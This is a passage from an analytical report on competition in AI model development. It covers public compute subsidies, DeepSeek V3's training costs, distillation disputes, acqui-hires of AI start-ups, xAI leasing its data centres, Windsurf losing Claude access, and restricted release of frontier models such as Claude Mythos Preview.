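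The news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. The whole pool could deliver that in about ten days. The total may leave out larger allocations for the 20 groups building Indian foundation models, but even several times as many hours would leave most of a year's capacity unused. This supports the official's complaint of low uptake. It also suggests price was not the main obstacle for many Indian builders, unless the application process or the type of chip put them off.

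In response, the government plans to take on more of the risk. In the next round, it plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of their time in advance. At Rs 115 per GPU-hour, this would cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half the mission's original budget. The purchase would protect suppliers from weak demand, but taxpayers would pay for any idle hours.

Sahdev thinks the mission is spending its money in the wrong place. Over 40 per cent of its budget goes to compute, which he argues will get cheaper without help, while collecting data in India's many languages takes deliberate effort. But chip time can also get more expensive, as it did when Amazon raised its prices in January 2026, and a country that is already behind falls further behind if it waits for cheaper chips.

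### Scale and results

At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about $108 million a day, and with a euro worth $1.15, the public programmes' budgets would last this long:

| Programme | Budget | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 8 hours |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 22 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission, including its non-compute parts | About $1.1 billion | 10 days |
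| EU gigafactories, money committed | About €1 billion | 11 days |
| EU gigafactories, full target | €30 billion | 10 to 11 months |

The comparison is harsh on these programmes, because Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers and the NAIRR centre's budget pays for running a service rather than for a stock of chips. Still, it shows that none of them could put a newcomer at the frontier, except perhaps the gigafactories, if most of their capacity went to one laboratory.

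Matching the followers is a more realistic target. The compute part of India's budget, about $450 million, would pay for roughly three years of MiniMax's research compute at its 2025 level. India has instead divided its support among 20 model developers and hundreds of smaller projects, which gives more people a chance but makes it less likely that any of them can keep up with the leading followers.

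One of the 20, Sarvam, has also attracted private money. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the state is to receive a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in return for subsidised compute, alongside a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Investors might have backed Sarvam without the subsidy, so the round is weak evidence that public compute attracted them.

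The figures for all these programmes cover the chips and hours provided and the teams supported, but not what difference the support made. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. If 60 per cent of the winners had trained and released a model two years later, against 45 per cent of the others, the 15-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. This estimate would be too low if many of the unsuccessful applicants had found chips elsewhere.

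## What individual cases show about entering, being bought and losing access

A single case can prove that something is possible. If one company has trained a strong model for a few million dollars, training one doesn't always cost a billion. Cases are a poor guide to how often things happen, because journalists pick the striking ones. Ten well-known start-ups that sold themselves to large companies might be ten out of twelve start-ups or ten out of a thousand. The people involved also have reasons to present their decisions favorably. For example, a founder who has just joined Microsoft is unlikely to say that his old company was failing.

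### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of cheap entry is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started in 2023. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, added up the chip time for its V3 model and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
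| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek had 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, so the whole job would have taken about 57 days. An entrant that had to rent the same chips for a full year would pay $36 million. Buying them at the $40,000 each assumed earlier for the invented training run would cost $82 million.

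V3's reported chip-hours look right, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and gets about 2.5 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, eleven times as many, and its training took eleven times V3's reported chip-hours. These ratios match partly by chance, because DeepSeek also saved chip-hours with less precise arithmetic and lost some by using slower chips.

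DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The figure covers only chip time, so it also omits salaries and data. Nor does it include the cost of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. If V3's final run accounted for the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on compute to develop V3.

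The DeepSeek case shows that a team outside the largest companies could train a model comparable to GPT-4o with about 2,000 chips. It is weaker evidence that a team without rich backers could do the same. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's chips, and Liang told an interviewer that "Money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was American restrictions on chip exports.

### Where followers found their money

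In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. That is more than 2,000 times what V3's training run cost. A sum this large suggests that Liang no longer expects a hedge fund's profits to be enough, though DeepSeek may be raising more than it needs because investors are eager.

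Other Chinese entrants started with money from other businesses. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that now build their own language models. Its subjects include the game studio miHoyo, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan. Such companies can pay for research out of existing sales, much as Google does.

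Followers' models are good enough to win some direct comparisons. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages in one attempt, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The same article, which summarises a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the best open models two to five months behind on a general ranking. In November the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open model by number of parameters, but People's Daily Online is a state outlet with a strong incentive to praise the model, and size alone is a poor measure of quality.

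Mistral is the main example outside China and the United States. It released its first model, a small one with seven billion parameters, within about five months of its founding in 2023. It later sold a large stake to ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and began equipping its own data centre near Paris. The $3.5 billion it raised in the third quarter of 2026 is about thirty times its first round. DeepSeek and Mistral both entered cheaply, then needed far more capital to stay. A follower that entered cheaply and then ran out of money would be much less famous, so these cases don't show how many have done so.

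### Learning from rivals' outputs

Followers may have saved money by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says MiniMax took 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid about $390,000, a tiny fraction of its research budget.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies' joint advisory (2026) describes distillation as the core of the developers' strategy and credits it with shortening their development and cutting their spending. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which accused seven Chinese laboratories, measured how much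 of China's progress came from distillation. The design of DeepSeek's V3 saved a lot of computing whether or not its training data included answers from other companies' models.

xAI, an American laboratory, has done the same. Musk has acknowledged that it used OpenAI's models for part of Grok's training. xAI also spent months training coding models on Claude's output, and some of its engineers reportedly kept using Claude after Anthropic cut off the company's access (虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026)).

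This matters to the argument that AI isn't a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following is cheap, and a follower could benefit from both without using the leader's model. If the agencies are right, some of the savings came from a third source, which the leaders can try to block.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing conversation histories in ways that exposed the model's reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from one another. Washington had not yet put the accused companies on its trade blacklist. In November, however, the Commerce Department introduced a new rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and their American rivals. According to Reuters' *China Taps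 US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), one reason to act on both fronts is that distillation could undercut the limits on chip sales.

Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier when it is released. With six months between releases, the gap grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, so the company's best model is seven months behind on average. With twelve months between releases, the average is ten. Moonshot would still be a follower, but its customers would spend much more of the year with an outdated model.

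Distillation is unlikely to stop altogether, because customers who buy a model's answers can use them to train another model. The developer can make copying slower and more expensive, and it can keep its best model off the market.

### Selling the team instead of the company

Three well-funded American start-ups that trained their own models gave up doing so in 2024. In each case a large company hired the founders and paid for a licence to the technology, and left the start-up itself in existence. Deals like this close quickly and are less likely than an ordinary takeover to meet a long merger review. The sums below come from press reports:

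| Start-up | Raised from investors | Hired by | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million |
| Adept | About $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million |
| Character.AI | About $190 million | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion |

Adept's case offers the clearest evidence on whether capital was the cause. The company wanted to build agents that operate ordinary software. When its founders left, it explained that continuing to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

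Inflection's case is harder to interpret. It had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of his staff. Its newest model came close to GPT-4, but the company lacked income. Its chatbot, Pi, was free and had about a million daily users, while ChatGPT had many times more. Inflection could pay for its next training run, but it had little to show the investors it would need for the one after that. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

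Both the cost of training models and the people Google could hire mattered in the case of Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters. Dominic Perella, who took over as interim chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. But Google paid about fourteen times what investors had put in, far more than a rescue would have required, and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, who had left Google in 2021.

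Character.AI then relied more on models that others had trained, becoming an application builder. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. The lawsuits must have lowered that price, but much of the company's value had probably left with the founders two years earlier.

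The investors and founders of these companies did reasonably well. A founder who knows that Google or Microsoft may pay for the team has more reason to start a laboratory. But three independent developers had gone within six months.

### xAI becomes a landlord

xAI, whose fast rise once suggested that the frontier was open to anyone willing to pay, is the strongest case against the idea that money is enough. By the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with perhaps a million at Anthropic and 1.7 million at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX. Three months later SpaceX rented the whole of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to Anthropic.

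Lack of capital doesn't explain why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that xAI had struggled to link Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, and that the building held several generations of Nvidia chips on an ageing network. Training a large model on mixed chips is inefficient because the fast ones wait for the slow ones. 虎嗅网 reports that xAI had also lost eight co-founders, and that its team for the main stage of training had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

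Those problems explain the first lease better than the later deals. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour. That is more than twice what Amazon charged in January for short reservations of an H200, though the chips Google is renting are probably newer and faster. Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. In August Musk briefly renamed a staff chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete". Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, offers three explanations: SpaceX wanted good figures for its stock-market listing in June, compute was scarce, and xAI was unusually good at building data centres. He thinks all three probably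 played a part.

A laboratory with millions of paying customers earns more from an hour of chip time than one with a less popular chatbot, so it can offer to rent the weaker laboratory's chips for more than that laboratory would earn by using them. Owning chips therefore doesn't protect a developer from being outbid for them, though the developer does collect the rent.

SpaceX still develops its Grok chatbot, though it has closed some projects, and it plans to spend $74 billion on new data centres in Texas and Arizona (Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*). Musk has described the Anthropic lease as a short-term arrangement, but SpaceX's leasing business was still growing in the autumn. SpaceX had discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, and Musk said in late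 November that Google wanted more (Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*).

### Windsurf and its supplier

Application builders need much less capital, and their most serious problems tend to come from suppliers. Windsurf sold an AI coding program, and many of its customers wanted to use it with Anthropic's Claude models. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, it didn't give Windsurf direct access. In early June, it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models with less than a week's notice.

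Windsurf objected that it had been willing to pay for all the capacity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic publicly replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. Both reasons make commercial sense, and Windsurf could do nothing about either. It bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other hosts and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts.

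The sale to OpenAI then fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology. On 11 July Google hired Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, along with a co-founder and some of the researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand, the customers and most of the staff. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude under the new owner.

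Nobody has shown that losing Claude broke up the company, since the failed sale alone would have been enough. The case does show that a supplier can cut off a healthy customer within days, and that being able to switch models only partly protects a company whose customers want a particular one. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors of a similar risk from its own suppliers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for compute first.

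A supplier can also compete with its customers while still serving them. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor, a code editor that sells access to Claude. Cursor responded by training its own models and has survived well. By June 2026 SpaceX held an option to buy it for $60 billion, according to 虎嗅网. In February 2026 Anthropic released add-ons for its office assistant, including one that reviews contracts. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and uses Claude in some products, fell by more than a tenth in a day. That fall reflects investors' fears, which may not match the eventual effect on the business. The studies of app stores found that a platform's entry hurts some rivals and helps others.

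### Terms that forbid building a rival

Model developers also limit competition by contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product or service, as well as to train a competing model. A start-up that uses Claude to write a coding assistant could be in breach on a literal reading, although Anthropic sells to many such companies.

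Anthropic has enforced its terms against large companies. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, but said it would still allow safety and comparison tests. A month later it barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

Developers have a fair case for these rules, because a company that spends billions on research would struggle to recover the money if a rival could buy the results for a few hundred thousand dollars. But the rules also apply to a university spin-off that wants to train a small specialist model on a strong model's answers. Open-weight models with permissive licences are the obvious way around this, so independent developers benefit if followers keep publishing them.

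### Models that outsiders cannot buy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it generally. It offered the model to about fifty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and asked them to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Many start-ups could have paid that for a few important jobs, but Anthropic wasn't selling to them, so more capital would not have given them access.

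OpenAI took a similar step that month with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests about computer security, and offered it only to security specialists it had vetted.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much stronger models than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

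The safety argument for staggering access is that defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could use the model to find such flaws too. If a hospital needs 60 days to install a fix and an attacker needs five to exploit the flaw, releasing the model to both at once leaves the hospital exposed for 55 days. Giving software maintainers early access closes some of that gap, and it makes sense to start with the companies whose software runs on the most machines.

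The alternative is to rely on filters that block dangerous requests, but Amodei's pause implies that he doesn't yet trust them enough. Withdrawing a model from an API can't undo an attack that has already happened. The head start is limited, however, because open-weight models have been reaching the leaders' level in cybersecurity within four to seven months. Keeping a model back for years would protect people only if followers took much longer to catch up. Anthropic also acknowledged to Axios that a model isn't safe merely because it stays inside the company that built it.

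Giving only selected companies access to Mythos Preview raises a competition concern. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could offer their customers whatever the model found, while a security start-up with better ideas had to use a weaker model. The largest companies maintain the most important software, so a sensible safety rule will tend to favour them even if nobody intends this. Anthropic also let maintainers of free software apply for access, which helps some outsiders but few founders.

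A laboratory could go further and keep its best model internal, using it to write its own products and speed up its research. Its customers and followers would then have nothing comparable to rent or learn from. Amodei has promised one limit, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That wait is short compared with a lag of several months.

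Outsiders could accept restricted release more easily if developers published the conditions for access and let a third party check how they applied them. OpenAI's vetting comes closer to this because individual specialists can apply and prove who they are, but the company deciding on an application may still compete with the applicant.
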